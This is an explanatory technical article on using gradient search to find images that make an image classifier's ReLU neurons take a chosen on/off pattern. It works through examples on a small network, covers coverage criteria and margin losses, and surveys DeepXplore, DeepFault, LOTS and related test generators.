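# Finding inputs that produce a chosen neuron activation pattern by gradient search

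## What is an activation pattern, and why look for an input that produces a given one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the result. A neuron is on if it outputs a positive number and off otherwise. An activation pattern is a record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input.

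Finding the activation pattern of a given image takes a single run of the network. It is harder to choose a pattern first and then find an image that produces it. Testers of image classifiers face this problem because collected photographs tend to activate the same combinations of neurons, and a fault may depend on a combination that none of the photographs produces. They usually use a gradient search, which starts from a real image and changes its pixel values step by step to bring the chosen neurons closer to the required state. The search can fail because it gets stuck or because no image produces the chosen pattern. An image that has the right pattern may also be unrecognisable, which limits its use as a test.

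### Signs, patterns and regions

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, called the pre-activation, and then applies an activation function to it. Most work on this subject uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron's activation sign is plus if the neuron is on for an input and minus if it is off, so for ReLU it is the sign of the pre-activation.

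Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, followed by two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, and all its biases are zero. The first hidden layer computes

z1 = 4x1 + x2, z2 = −2x2, z3 = −x1 + x2.

Write a1, a2 and a3 for these numbers after ReLU. The second hidden layer computes

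z4 = 2a1 − 7a2 + a3, z5 = 3a1 + 6a2 − 5a3, z6 = −a1 + 4a2 + 9a3.

For the input (0, 1), the first layer's pre-activations are 1, −2 and 1, so their signs are plus, minus, plus. ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so the second layer receives 1, 0 and 1. Its pre-activations are 3, −2 and 8, so their signs are again plus, minus, plus. The table includes three more inputs.

| Input | z1, z2, z3 | z4, z5, z6 | Signs |
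|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 3, −2, 8 | + − + , + − + |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14, 12, 8 | − + − , − + + |
| (3, −1) | 11, 2, −4 | 8, 45, −3 | + + − , + + − |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 | + 0 − , + + − |

The last row contains a pre-activation of exactly zero, and papers differ on its sign. Sun and colleagues count it as plus. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, and Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as off. The choice matters only for inputs exactly on the boundary between on and off.

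A full pattern gives the sign of every hidden neuron. Geng and colleagues also allow partial patterns, in which a star marks each neuron whose sign is left unspecified. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable full patterns, so the small network has 64. The partial pattern (+, −, +, \*, \*, \*) covers eight of them. The target pattern is the full or partial pattern that a tester wants to produce. It is infeasible if no permitted input produces it.

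All inputs that share one full pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each ReLU either always copies its pre-activation or always outputs zero, so the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). For example, where the first layer has the signs plus, minus, plus, z5 is 17x1 − 2x2. The condition on each sign is then a linear inequality in x1 and x2, so the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

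The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons whose signs differ. Between the patterns at (0, 1) and (0, −1) it is five, since only neuron 6 keeps its sign. It is a poor guide to the distance between images, though. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the Hamming distance to the starting pattern can shrink as you move along a straight line through the input space, which requires at least two hidden layers. This happens in the small network on the line from (0.1, 1) to (0.1, −1). Neuron 6 is on, then off, then on again, and the distance to the starting pattern rises to four, drops to three and ends at five.

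The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes when each of its variables changes slightly. During training, the variables are the weights and biases, and the training images stay fixed. A search for a test image instead treats the image as the variable and keeps the weights and biases fixed. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) describe their gradient this way in *DeepXplore*, the first system to guide tests of this kind by the neurons they switch on. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) likewise explains that training updates the parameters to reduce a loss (a number that measures the error), while test generation updates the input.

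At the input (0, 1), the gradient of z5 with respect to the input is (17, −2). Its gradient with respect to neuron 5's weights is (1, 0, 1), the three values the neuron receives from the first layer. A tester must leave the network unchanged and so can use only the first gradient. It shows that z5 rises quickly with x1, and moving x1 from 0 to 0.12 is enough to turn neuron 5 on without changing any other sign.

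### Why a tester chooses particular patterns

Testers of ordinary software track which parts of a program their tests have executed. Tracking lines of code doesn't help with a neural network, because practically every input runs all of them. Pei and colleagues picked ten random test inputs for each of fifteen networks, and each set of ten executed every line of code. Inputs differ instead in which neurons they activate, so Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, compare activation patterns with the execution paths of a program. Testers can't cover every pattern in a network of realistic size, so they adopt a coverage criterion, a rule that selects some patterns or parts of patterns to aim for.

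Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies in this line of work in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They describe its underlying assumption as the idea that tests which exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. That assumption is open to doubt, but it explains where target patterns come from.

Pei and colleagues introduced the oldest criterion, **neuron coverage**, which is the share of neurons that at least one input in the test set switches on. (Their printed formula has "for all inputs", which fits neither their text nor their results.) A neuron is on when its output exceeds a threshold, which may be zero or higher. With a threshold of zero, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together switch on all six neurons of the small network, so neuron coverage reaches 100 per cent after two of the 64 patterns.

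**Coverage of t-way combinations** is measured over every group of t neurons within a layer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, took the idea from ordinary software testing, where most faults involve an interaction of only a few parameters. Each group has 2^t possible sign settings, so a pair has four and a triple has eight. Their dense measure is the share of all these settings that the test set produces. Their sparse measure is stricter and is the share of groups for which the test set produces every setting. The first layer of the small network has three pairs and so twelve settings. The two inputs that gave full neuron coverage produce six of the twelve, but not all four for any pair.

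Ma and colleagues illustrate the count with four neurons and four tests:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on |

The tests show only 20 of the 24 settings across the six pairs of neurons, even though every neuron is on in half the tests. The four missing settings are those in which neurons 1 and 3 differ or neurons 2 and 4 differ, because the neurons in each of those pairs are always both on or both off. Dense coverage is therefore 83.3 per cent, and sparse coverage is four pairs out of six.

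The gaps widen quickly as the layer and the groups get larger. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs with 8,064 settings, and 41,664 triples with 333,312 settings. Each image shows one setting of each group, so the first image covers a quarter of the pair settings, and later images add only settings not yet seen. Rare combinations stay missing. Suppose three neurons are each on for one image in 20, independently of one another. All three are then on together for one image in 8,000. The test set of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, has 10,000 images and would contain about one such case. Four such neurons would all be on together for one image in 160,000, and the test set would probably contain no such case.

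Real neurons are not independent, and for the odd combinations that can make things worse. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that is on for noses and another that is on for red things. If the network takes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary photographs will hardly ever reveal it, since few of them show clowns. (They add that one cannot always assign a neuron to a nameable feature.)

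Measurements partly agree with the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues took 50 MNIST images and made 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of each, changing every pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the copies of one image produced all four settings for only 2.28 per cent of neuron pairs in one network and 1.18 per cent in another. They produced roughly a third of all settings, and a single image already produces a quarter. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the copies stay close to the original image.

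Different real images vary more in which neurons they activate. Pei and colleagues found that ten random MNIST images covered between 25.7 and 33.1 per cent of the neurons in three small networks, and that the whole test set covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent. Their threshold in this experiment was 0.75 instead of zero, so many of the neurons they counted as uncovered may well have had activations above zero, which is all a plus sign requires. Some combinations will also be missing because no input can produce them, and coverage figures don't distinguish these from combinations that are merely rare.

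**Sign-sign coverage** brings in the next layer. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues adapted it from a rule in avionics guidance for the most critical software, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently. For a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next, the criterion requires two inputs such that

- neuron i has different signs for the two inputs,
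- every other neuron in the layer of i keeps its sign,
- neuron j has different signs for the two inputs.

A test set that meets this condition for every such pair of neurons also reaches full neuron coverage of those neurons, because a neuron that flips is on for one of the two inputs.

The worked example uses neurons 1 and 4, with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). Both neurons go from plus to minus, and neuron 3 stays off. Neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 0 for the first input and 2 for the second, so the example satisfies the definition only if zero counts as a plus. The criterion is also supposed to capture the effect of neuron 1, but the change in neuron 1 only lowers z4 from 0.8 to 0. The remaining drop to −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose value grew while its sign stayed the same. Replacing (0.1, 0) with (3, −1) fixes both problems, because neuron 2 then has the value 2 for both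 inputs, neuron 3 is off for both, and switching neuron 1 off takes z4 from 8 to −14 by itself. So a pair of inputs can satisfy the definition without showing the causal link that motivates it, because the link depends on values that the signs leave out.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposes combining the two ideas by covering combinations of neurons within a layer together with their effect on a neuron in the next layer.

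All three criteria produce target patterns, but these differ greatly in how many signs they fix. The target for an uncovered neuron has one plus and stars everywhere else. The target for an uncovered t-way setting fixes t signs. Once the first input is known, the target for sign-sign coverage fixes the signs of a whole layer and one neuron beyond it, or 65 signs for a layer of 64 neurons. In the small network, starting from (3, −1), the target for the pair just discussed is (−, +, −, −, \*, \*).

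Besides coverage, runtime monitoring can also supply target patterns. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that watches a classifier in use. For each class, the monitor stores a comfort zone, which consists of the patterns that one layer produced on correctly classified training images and all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of them. An image whose pattern falls just outside the zone would be a natural test of the monitor.

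Formal verification, which aims at proofs instead of tests, also uses patterns. Geng and colleagues use a partial pattern to specify a class, and the claim to prove is that every input with this pattern receives this class. An input that has the pattern but receives another class refutes the claim. Verification programs can also use partial patterns internally. NeuralSAT, for example, searches a tree in which each path is a partial pattern, according to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024).

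### Tasks that look similar

Gradient searches on the input have several other uses, which are easy to confuse. Activation maximisation looks for an input that makes one neuron's output as large as possible. It places no condition on the other neurons, and it keeps increasing the output long after the sign is right. At (0, 1) the gradient of z1 is (4, 1). Adding this gradient to the input gives (4, 2), which raises z1 from 1 to 18 but lowers z3 from 1 to −2, breaking the first-layer pattern plus, minus, plus. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) raises a different objection, that activation maximisation can help to explain a prediction but provides no specification in terms of a pattern.

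Matching exact activation values is much stricter than matching signs. The first-layer outputs 1, 0 and 1 require 4x1 + x2 = 1 and −x1 + x2 = 1, and only (0, 1) satisfies both equations. The signs plus, minus, plus hold throughout a wedge of the plane that also contains (0, 5) and (0.5, 1). Ma and colleagues give the practical reason for working with on and off: a neuron's output can take infinitely many values, so these must be divided into intervals before anything can be counted.

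Guo and colleagues describe finer criteria than on or off, which divide the range of a neuron's values on the training data into k sections and count the sections reached. Sun and colleagues also have criteria for large changes in a neuron's value that leave its sign the same. For example, neuron 5 falls from 12 at (0, −1) to 2.1 at (0.1, −0.1) but stays on.

An adversarial attack aims to change the network's output. In the definition that Geng and colleagues use, the attacker looks for an input that differs from a reference image by no more than a small amount in each pixel but that the network assigns to a different class. The attacker doesn't need to produce any particular pattern in the hidden layers. A search for a target pattern instead aims only to match the hidden neurons' activation pattern, whether or not the label changes. Within one activation region the network is affine but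 generally not constant, so two images with identical patterns can receive different labels. Images with very different patterns can also receive the same label.

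## How does a gradient search push chosen neurons to the required signs?

The gradient search minimizes the margin loss, which measures how far each chosen neuron's pre-activation still has to move. This loss shrinks gradually as the image approaches the target pattern, so its gradient can guide the search. The Hamming distance to the target changes only when a neuron flips. A very small change to the image usually flips nothing, so the gradient of the Hamming distance is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

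### The margin loss and its gradient

Write zᵢ for the pre-activation of chosen neuron i, sᵢ for its target sign (+1 for on, −1 for off) and m for the margin, a small positive number. The margin loss of an input x is

L(x) = Σ max(0, m − sᵢ·zᵢ(x)),

where the sum runs over the chosen neurons. The product sᵢ·zᵢ is positive when neuron i has its target sign. Once the product reaches m, the neuron adds nothing to the loss. Until then it adds its shortfall, m − sᵢ·zᵢ. Neurons marked with a star in the target pattern don't appear in the sum at all.

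The gradient follows term by term. A neuron that has reached its margin contributes zero. A neuron with a shortfall contributes the gradient of m − sᵢ·zᵢ, which is −sᵢ∇zᵢ, where ∇zᵢ is the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the input. Therefore

∇L(x) = −Σ sᵢ∇zᵢ(x), summed over the chosen neurons with sᵢ·zᵢ < m.

The search subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the image. Each neuron with a shortfall contributes a change in the direction that raises its pre-activation if its target is plus and lowers it if its target is minus.

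For a neuron in the first layer, ∇zᵢ is its list of weights. For a later neuron, it is a weighted sum of the gradients of the neurons in the previous layer that are on. In the small network at (0, 1), neurons 1 and 3 are on and feed neuron 5 with weights 3 and −5, so ∇z₅ = 3·(4, 1) − 5·(−1, 1) = (17, −2). Software computes the gradient of the whole sum in one backward pass, however many neurons the target includes.

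If all the chosen neurons are in the first layer, every zᵢ is an affine function of the image and the loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. A search with small enough steps then fails only if it runs out of steps or if no permitted image meets the margins. This guarantee doesn't hold for deeper neurons, because ∇zᵢ changes whenever an earlier neuron flips, and the search can stall even when a suitable image exists.

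### The search loop

The whole procedure is short.

1. Choose a seed input, preferably one whose pattern is already close to the target, and make a working copy.
2. Run the network on the working copy and compute the loss.
3. Round the pixels to values that an image file can hold and check the signs of the chosen neurons. If they all match the target, stop and keep the rounded image.
4. Otherwise compute ∇L and subtract the step size times ∇L from the working copy.
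5. Clip every pixel to the permitted range, and to the permitted distance from the seed if there is one.
6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, restart from another seed or give up.

The check uses the signs, not the loss, because an image can have the right pattern while one neuron is still short of its margin. It is applied to the rounded image, which is the one the tester will keep. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used a loop of this kind on face images. They tested a rounded copy after every step but continued from the unrounded one. If the loop rounded its working copy each time, any change smaller than half a brightness level would be lost, and a pixel that needed many small changes would stay at its original value.

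The limit on steps is a practical choice. Rozsa and colleagues stopped after 500 steps, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) always ran 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that the pattern is infeasible.

Sun and colleagues use a similar loop to find a second input that forms a suitable pair with a given one. Their program samples a starting point, checks the sign conditions after each step and adjusts the step size by binary search. However, it follows the gradient of the network's own function and uses the sign conditions only to choose whether to move up or down that gradient. With the margin loss, the chosen neurons determine the direction of each step, which matters more as the target fixes more signs.

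### Four steps on the small network

In this example, the search starts from the seed (0, 1), where the first layer has the signs plus, minus, plus. The target for that layer is plus, plus, minus, so neuron 1 must stay on, neuron 2 must turn on and neuron 3 must turn off. The margin and step size are both 0.1. The example needs no clipping because this network accepts negative inputs.

At the seed the pre-activations are 1, −2 and 1. Neuron 1 is past its margin and adds nothing. Neuron 2 adds 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 and neuron 3 adds 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the loss is 3.2. The gradients of z2 and z3 are (0, −2) and (−1, 1), which gives

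∇L = −[(+1)·(0, −2) + (−1)·(−1, 1)] = (−1, 3).

Subtracting 0.1 times this vector takes the input to (0.1, 0.7).

| Input | z1, z2, z3 | Shortfalls | Loss | ∇L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 0, 2.1, 1.1 | 3.2 | (−1, 3) |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 1.1, −1.4, 0.6 | 0, 1.5, 0.7 | 2.2 | (−1, 3) |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1.2, −0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 | (−1, 3) |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 1.3, −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | (0, 2) |
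| (0.3, −0.1) | 1.1, 0.2, −0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Neuron 3 passes its margin on the third step and stops contributing to the gradient. Only neuron 2 still has a shortfall, so the last step changes x2 alone. That step also lowers z1 from 1.3 to 1.1. If z1 had fallen below 0.1, neuron 1 would have contributed to the gradient again and pushed the input back toward a higher z1.

A smaller step size makes the search more precise but slower. With a step of 0.01, the same search takes 37 steps and ends at (0.28, −0.02), slightly closer to the seed. With a step of 1, it reaches (1, −2) in a single update, almost three times as far from the seed. Pei and colleagues note that in their own search, a large step can cause swings back and forth around the best point, while a small one requires more rounds.

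### Pre-activations and the margin

The loss uses pre-activations because a pre-activation shows how far an inactive neuron is from turning on and can go negative by any amount, whereas the output of an inactive ReLU neuron is always 0. At (0, 1) the output of neuron 2 is 0, and it stays at 0 under any small change of the input. In a loss built from outputs, neuron 2 would therefore have a shortfall of 0.1 with a gradient of zero, and nothing would push it towards turning on. Only neuron 3 would affect the search, which would stop after five steps at (0.5, 0.5) with neuron 2 still off. The loss would be stuck at 0.2. Half of that would come from neuron 3, because removing its shortfall would take an output of -0.1, and a ReLU output can't be negative.

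Pei and colleagues maximise the output of a neuron that no earlier test has switched on. For a single ReLU neuron that is off, this term has zero gradient, so another part of their objective has to move the input until the neuron switches on. A loss based on pre-activations avoids the flat region of the chosen neuron's own ReLU, but flat regions in earlier layers can still block it, as later examples will show.

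Zhu and Cangelosi make a related choice at the network's output. Classifiers usually turn their final values into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each value by the sum of all the exponentials. A class can get a high probability merely because the values of the other classes have dropped, so Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the value that goes into the softmax.

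One purpose of the margin is to keep the search from stopping exactly on a boundary, where the sign depends on a convention. From the seed (0.5, 0.2), with a margin of zero and a step of 0.1, the search moves to (0.5, 0) and stops with a loss of zero, though z2 is exactly 0. Neuron 2 is on at that point by Sun and colleagues' convention but off by Geng and colleagues'. With a margin of 0.1, the search takes one more step to (0.5, −0.2), where z2 is 0.4 and neuron 2 is on under both conventions.

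The margin also protects the result against rounding. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to one of 256 brightness levels moves a pixel by at most 1/510. A first-layer pre-activation can then change by at most 1/510 of the sum of its absolute weights. For a neuron with 784 weights of average size 0.05, that is about 0.077, so a margin of 0.1 is enough. With a much larger margin, some activation regions would be too thin to contain any input that meets it. The search would then continue without success, even though the signs alone might be attainable.

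### Keeping deep layers from taking over

Pre-activations in different layers can differ greatly in scale, so two neurons with the same pre-activation can be at different distances from turning on. At (0, 1), z2 and z5 are both −2. The gradient of z2 has length 2, so the input must move at least 2/2 = 1 to turn on neuron 2. The gradient of z5 has length 17.1, so a move of 2/17.1, or about 0.12, is enough to turn on neuron 5. Dividing the absolute value of a pre-activation by the length of its gradient gives the distance to the point where the neuron flips, provided that no earlier neuron flips first.

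The plain margin loss ignores this difference, so a neuron with a long gradient can outweigh the others. Suppose that at (0, 1) the target requires only that neuron 1 be off and neuron 5 be on, which the input (0, −1) achieves. The loss term for neuron 1 pushes x1 down, and the term for neuron 5 pushes it up. The loss gradient is (4, 1) − (17, −2) = (−13, 3), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (1.3, 0.7). There, neuron 5 reaches 17.7, but neuron 1 has risen from 1 to 5.9 when it should have dropped below zero.

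Dividing each neuron's term by the length of its gradient gives the two terms equal strength. The step then goes to about (0.002, 0.964), where z1 has dropped to 0.97 and z5 has risen to −1.89. This small step improves both neurons. With two neurons, a small enough step always does so unless the moves that would improve them are exactly opposite, because the sum of two vectors of equal length points partly along each of them. With three or more neurons, the step can still make some of them worse. *DeepFault* (2019), a system that tries to raise the values of several suspicious neurons at once, faces the same conflict. If brightening a pixel raises one neuron's value and lowers another's, raising both may be impossible. Scaling can't remove this conflict, but it keeps the deepest layer from dominating the step by default.

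Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, use a loss similar to the scaled loss. They penalise each pre-activation whose sign disagrees with a desired pattern and divide it by the length of that neuron's gradient. Their loss has no margin, and they adjust the desired pattern during the search because they aim to raise or lower the network's output. They call the division essential because the deeper layers dominate the penalty without it.

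They measured a slightly milder effect themselves when they maximised the output of networks with random weights, with and without the division. In the smallest network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the best value was 43.95 with the division and 43.90 without. In the largest, with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, leaving out the division lowered the best value by about 4 per cent. They didn't count how many neurons reached a required sign, so the experiment supports the scaling only indirectly. Bad scaling probably hinders a search for dozens of fixed signs across several layers more than it hinders maximising a single output.

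Dividing by the length of each neuron's gradient takes more computation, because one backward pass gives only the gradient of a sum, so the search has to compute each chosen neuron's gradient separately. The divisor also needs a lower limit, since a neuron behind inactive ReLUs can have a gradient of length zero. When all the chosen neurons are in one layer and have gradients of similar length, the plain loss is often enough.

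### Raw steps and sign-only steps

The loop above moves each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient. Many adversarial attacks use only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by the same amount. (These are the signs of gradient entries, not activation signs.) On the small network, sign-only steps of 0.1 go from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9) and onwards along the diagonal. They take eleven steps instead of four and end at (0.6, −0.1), moving x1 twice as far as the raw steps did. This happens because x1 matters less than x2 for this target, and keeping only the signs discards that difference.

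Sign-only steps are better when the tester limits the change to each pixel separately. If no input value may change by more than 0.1, a sign-only step raises z1 by 4·0.1 + 1·0.1 = 0.5, the most the limit allows. A raw step shrunk to the same limit changes x1 by 0.1 but x2 by only 0.025, so it raises z1 by 0.425. The gap can be much wider in an image with thousands of pixels, most of which have small gradient entries. Sign-only steps also stay the same length when the gradient is tiny.

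As a compromise, Rozsa and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the most influential pixel changes by one brightness level and the others change proportionally less, whatever the gradient's overall size. They also cite earlier work in which raw-gradient attacks produced different images from sign-only attacks, and ones that were better for retraining a network. That result concerns retraining, so it doesn't show which kind of step reaches more target patterns. For a target pattern, it is sensible to use sign-only steps when the limit is on each pixel's change, and raw or proportionally scaled steps when the limit is on the total change.

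### Limits and extra terms

The margin loss has no term for how the image looks. Zhu and Cangelosi report that unrestricted gradient steps on pixels tend to produce fine-grained noise that activates the intended neurons but looks unnatural. Testers therefore limit how much the image may change.

Clipping is the simplest restriction, and it can make a target unreachable. In the worked example, z2 is −2x2, so neuron 2 turns on only when x2 is negative. If neither input value may change by more than 0.5, x2 can't drop below 0.5 and neuron 2 can't turn on. With a limit of 1.05, clipping moves the last point from (0.3, −0.1) to (0.3, −0.05), where every neuron still meets its margin. If the inputs were pixel values between 0 and 1, neuron 2 could never turn on.

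Clipping can also undo the progress made by the gradient step. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) raises this objection to a well-known adversarial attack that clips after each step, and proposes letting the image exceed the permitted distance for a while and adding the excess to the loss. The same method would work with a margin loss, provided that the final check includes the distance. Pei and colleagues instead alter the gradient before the step, so that the new image already satisfies their rules. A neater way to enforce the pixel range alone is to search over an unrestricted variable w and set each pixel to (tanh w + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1.

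A softer way to keep the image near its seed x₀ is to add a penalty λ‖x − x₀‖², the squared distance from the seed times a weight λ. In the worked example, the nearest input that meets all three margins is (0.05, −0.05), which is closer to the seed than the point the search found. A modest weight draws the search towards this input. With λ = 2, however, the search settles at (0.25, 0.25) with neuron 2 still off, because the penalty's gradient of (1, −3) cancels the margin loss's gradient of (−1, 3). A common remedy is to try several weights and keep the largest one for which the search still reaches the target.

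Some testers also want the image to expose a fault, and they add a term for that. Pei and colleagues start from an image that several networks put in the same class c. They then maximise

(confidence of the other networks in c) − λ₁·(confidence of one network in c) + λ₂·(output of one inactive neuron).

The first two terms drive one network to disagree with the rest, and λ₂ sets the weight of the neuron term. For a target pattern, one would replace the last term with the negative of the margin loss. Combining these terms helps find errors quickly, but when the search itself has pushed the label to change, the error is not evidence that the pattern contributed to it. A tester who wants to know whether unusual patterns cause mistakes should leave the label out of the loss and check it only after the search.

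### Matching values instead of signs

Attackers learned to copy whole sets of internal values before anyone searched for signs. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for a small change to a source image that would bring its values in one layer close to those of an unrelated guide image. They minimised the squared distance between the two sets of values, usually changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. In a test with 100 random pairs of photographs, the network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 per cent of cases and never the source's class.

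The match was close but not exact. With a tighter limit of 5 levels, the distance to the guide's values fell by at least a fifth in 99.9 per cent of more than 20,000 pairs. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours in the layer as the guide. The altered images would still have looked like the source images to a person.

Their optimisation method was expensive, and Rozsa and colleagues replaced it with the simple loop described above. They called the result layerwise origin-target synthesis, or LOTS. For an origin image x and a target vector t of values in a chosen layer, the loss is ½‖t − z(x)‖² and its gradient is

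Σ (zᵢ − tᵢ)∇zᵢ.

The sum runs over all neurons in the layer. The face experiments used values from a late layer before its ReLU was applied, so the target included negative values for inactive neurons.

One experiment used photographs of twelve people and tried to make each person imitate every other identity in a collection of 2,622. The target was the average vector of up to 50 images of that identity. Within 500 steps, every attempt came close enough to this average for a face-recognition system to accept the match. When the full network had to name the target identity, 41 to 45 attempts per person failed, mostly for the same identities. The perfect score on the first test depends on a generous definition of success, since the accepted distance was 630 on the layer's own scale. Neither test required the values to be equal or all the signs to agree.

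Exact values can be impossible to produce even when their signs are easy to produce. The first layer of the small network has three neurons but only two inputs, so requiring exact values gives three equations in two unknowns. The values (1, 1, −1) require x2 = −0.5 and x1 = 0.375, but these make z3 equal to −0.875 instead of −1. No input produces these values, although the input (0.3, −0.1) produces their signs. Real images have more pixels than the small network has inputs, but the pixel range and the distance limit restrict the pixel values, and larger layers add more equations.

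Value matching also adjusts neurons whose signs are already correct. Suppose the tester takes the target values from (3, −1), which are 11, 2 and −4. At the seed (0, 1), the gradient of the LOTS loss is (−45, 3), mainly because neuron 1 is at 1 and its target is 11. Neuron 1 already has the correct sign, so it adds nothing to the margin loss, whose gradient comes only from neurons 2 and 3. The sign search ended at (0.3, −0.1), where every sign is correct, but the neuron values there are still 10.7 away from the target values, compared with 11.9 at the seed.

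Closeness in value doesn't guarantee the right signs either. If the targets are the neuron values at (0.3, −0.1), the values at (0.3, 0.01) are within 0.27 of them, but z2 is −0.02, so neuron 2 is off instead of on. The squared distance treats a small error that crosses zero like any other small error. A tester who uses LOTS to reach an activation pattern therefore still has to check every sign, and neurons with values near zero may have the wrong one.

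## Which published generators aim at chosen neurons, and how often do they reach them?

The best-known generators of this kind date from 2017 to 2020, and their headline figures don't show how often a search produces a chosen activation pattern. Some count neurons whose values rose. Others count the neurons or combinations that a whole test set covered, whether or not a search targeted them. The closest to a success rate is a 2019 figure of over 90 per cent, but that search could try one seed after another until one worked.

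Raising a neuron's value, switching it on, and producing a joint pattern differ in difficulty. At the input (0, 1) in the small network, any small increase in x1 raises the pre-activation of neuron 5, but turning the neuron on takes a move of about 0.12. Turning neuron 5 on and neuron 1 off takes a move of more than 1, because x2 must drop from 1 to below 0. A high success rate for raising values is therefore weak evidence of a high rate for switching neurons on, and even weaker evidence of a high rate for joint patterns.

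*DeepFault* (2019) tries to raise the values of one to fifty neurons. DeepXplore (Pei and colleagues, 2017) tries to switch on one neuron at a time. ADAPT, from *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020), pushes up ten neurons at a time and learns which ones to choose. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) uses targets of three signs. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, has the most demanding targets, which prescribe the signs of a whole layer and of one neuron in the next.

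The table lists how often each generator reached its chosen neurons separately from the errors it caused. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

| Generator | Target | Published measure of reach | Wrong or conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepFault* | higher values for 1 to 50 neurons | 88 to 99% of chosen neurons rose | 84% in one MNIST setting, 10% in one CIFAR-10 setting |
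| DeepXplore | one inactive neuron on | neuron coverage up by 1.1 to 1.3 points | disagreements from 39 to 100% of seeds |
| ADAPT | higher values for 10 neurons | 3 times as effective as other tools at raising coverage | 6 times as effective at finding adversarial inputs |
| Triplet study | three signs | 31% coverage with 550 images | 87.8% of images |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | signs of a layer and one neuron beyond it | over 90% of targets | 84.36% of tests |
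| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet | the same, for groups of neurons | none | 10.5 to 14.6% of tests |

### Raising the values of suspicious neurons

*DeepFault* adapts a method that programmers use to locate bugs, which ranks the parts of a program by how often they ran in failed tests. DeepFault instead ranks hidden neurons by how often they were on when the network misclassified an image. For each neuron it counts four groups of test images:

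- W₁, misclassified with the neuron on,
- W₀, misclassified with the neuron off,
- R₁, correctly classified with the neuron on,
- R₀, correctly classified with the neuron off.

Three alternative formulas turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = p / (p + q), where p = W₁/(W₁ + W₀) and q = R₁/(R₁ + R₀)

Ochiai = W₁ / √((W₁ + W₀)(W₁ + R₁))

D\* = W₁³ / (R₁ + W₀)

Suppose the network misclassifies 10 of 100 images, and a neuron is on for 8 of those 10 and for 30 of the other 90. Its scores are then 0.71, 0.41 and 16. The scales differ, but only the ranking matters because the generator picks the k neurons with the highest scores. A high score shows only a correlation between the neuron being on and the network being wrong. For example, a neuron that responds to faint strokes may be on for many misread digits because faint digits are hard to read.

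The generator then takes an image that the network classifies correctly and computes the gradient of each chosen neuron's output. It averages these gradients, multiplies the average by a step size and adds the result to the image. No pixel may change by more than 10 per cent of its range. The published algorithm takes a single step, so unlike the loop in the previous section, it cannot adjust its direction.

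The test networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. An inactive neuron therefore still has a gradient, but the gradient is a hundred times smaller than it would be if the neuron were active. In the average, active neurons will usually outweigh the inactive ones, which a tester would most want to change.

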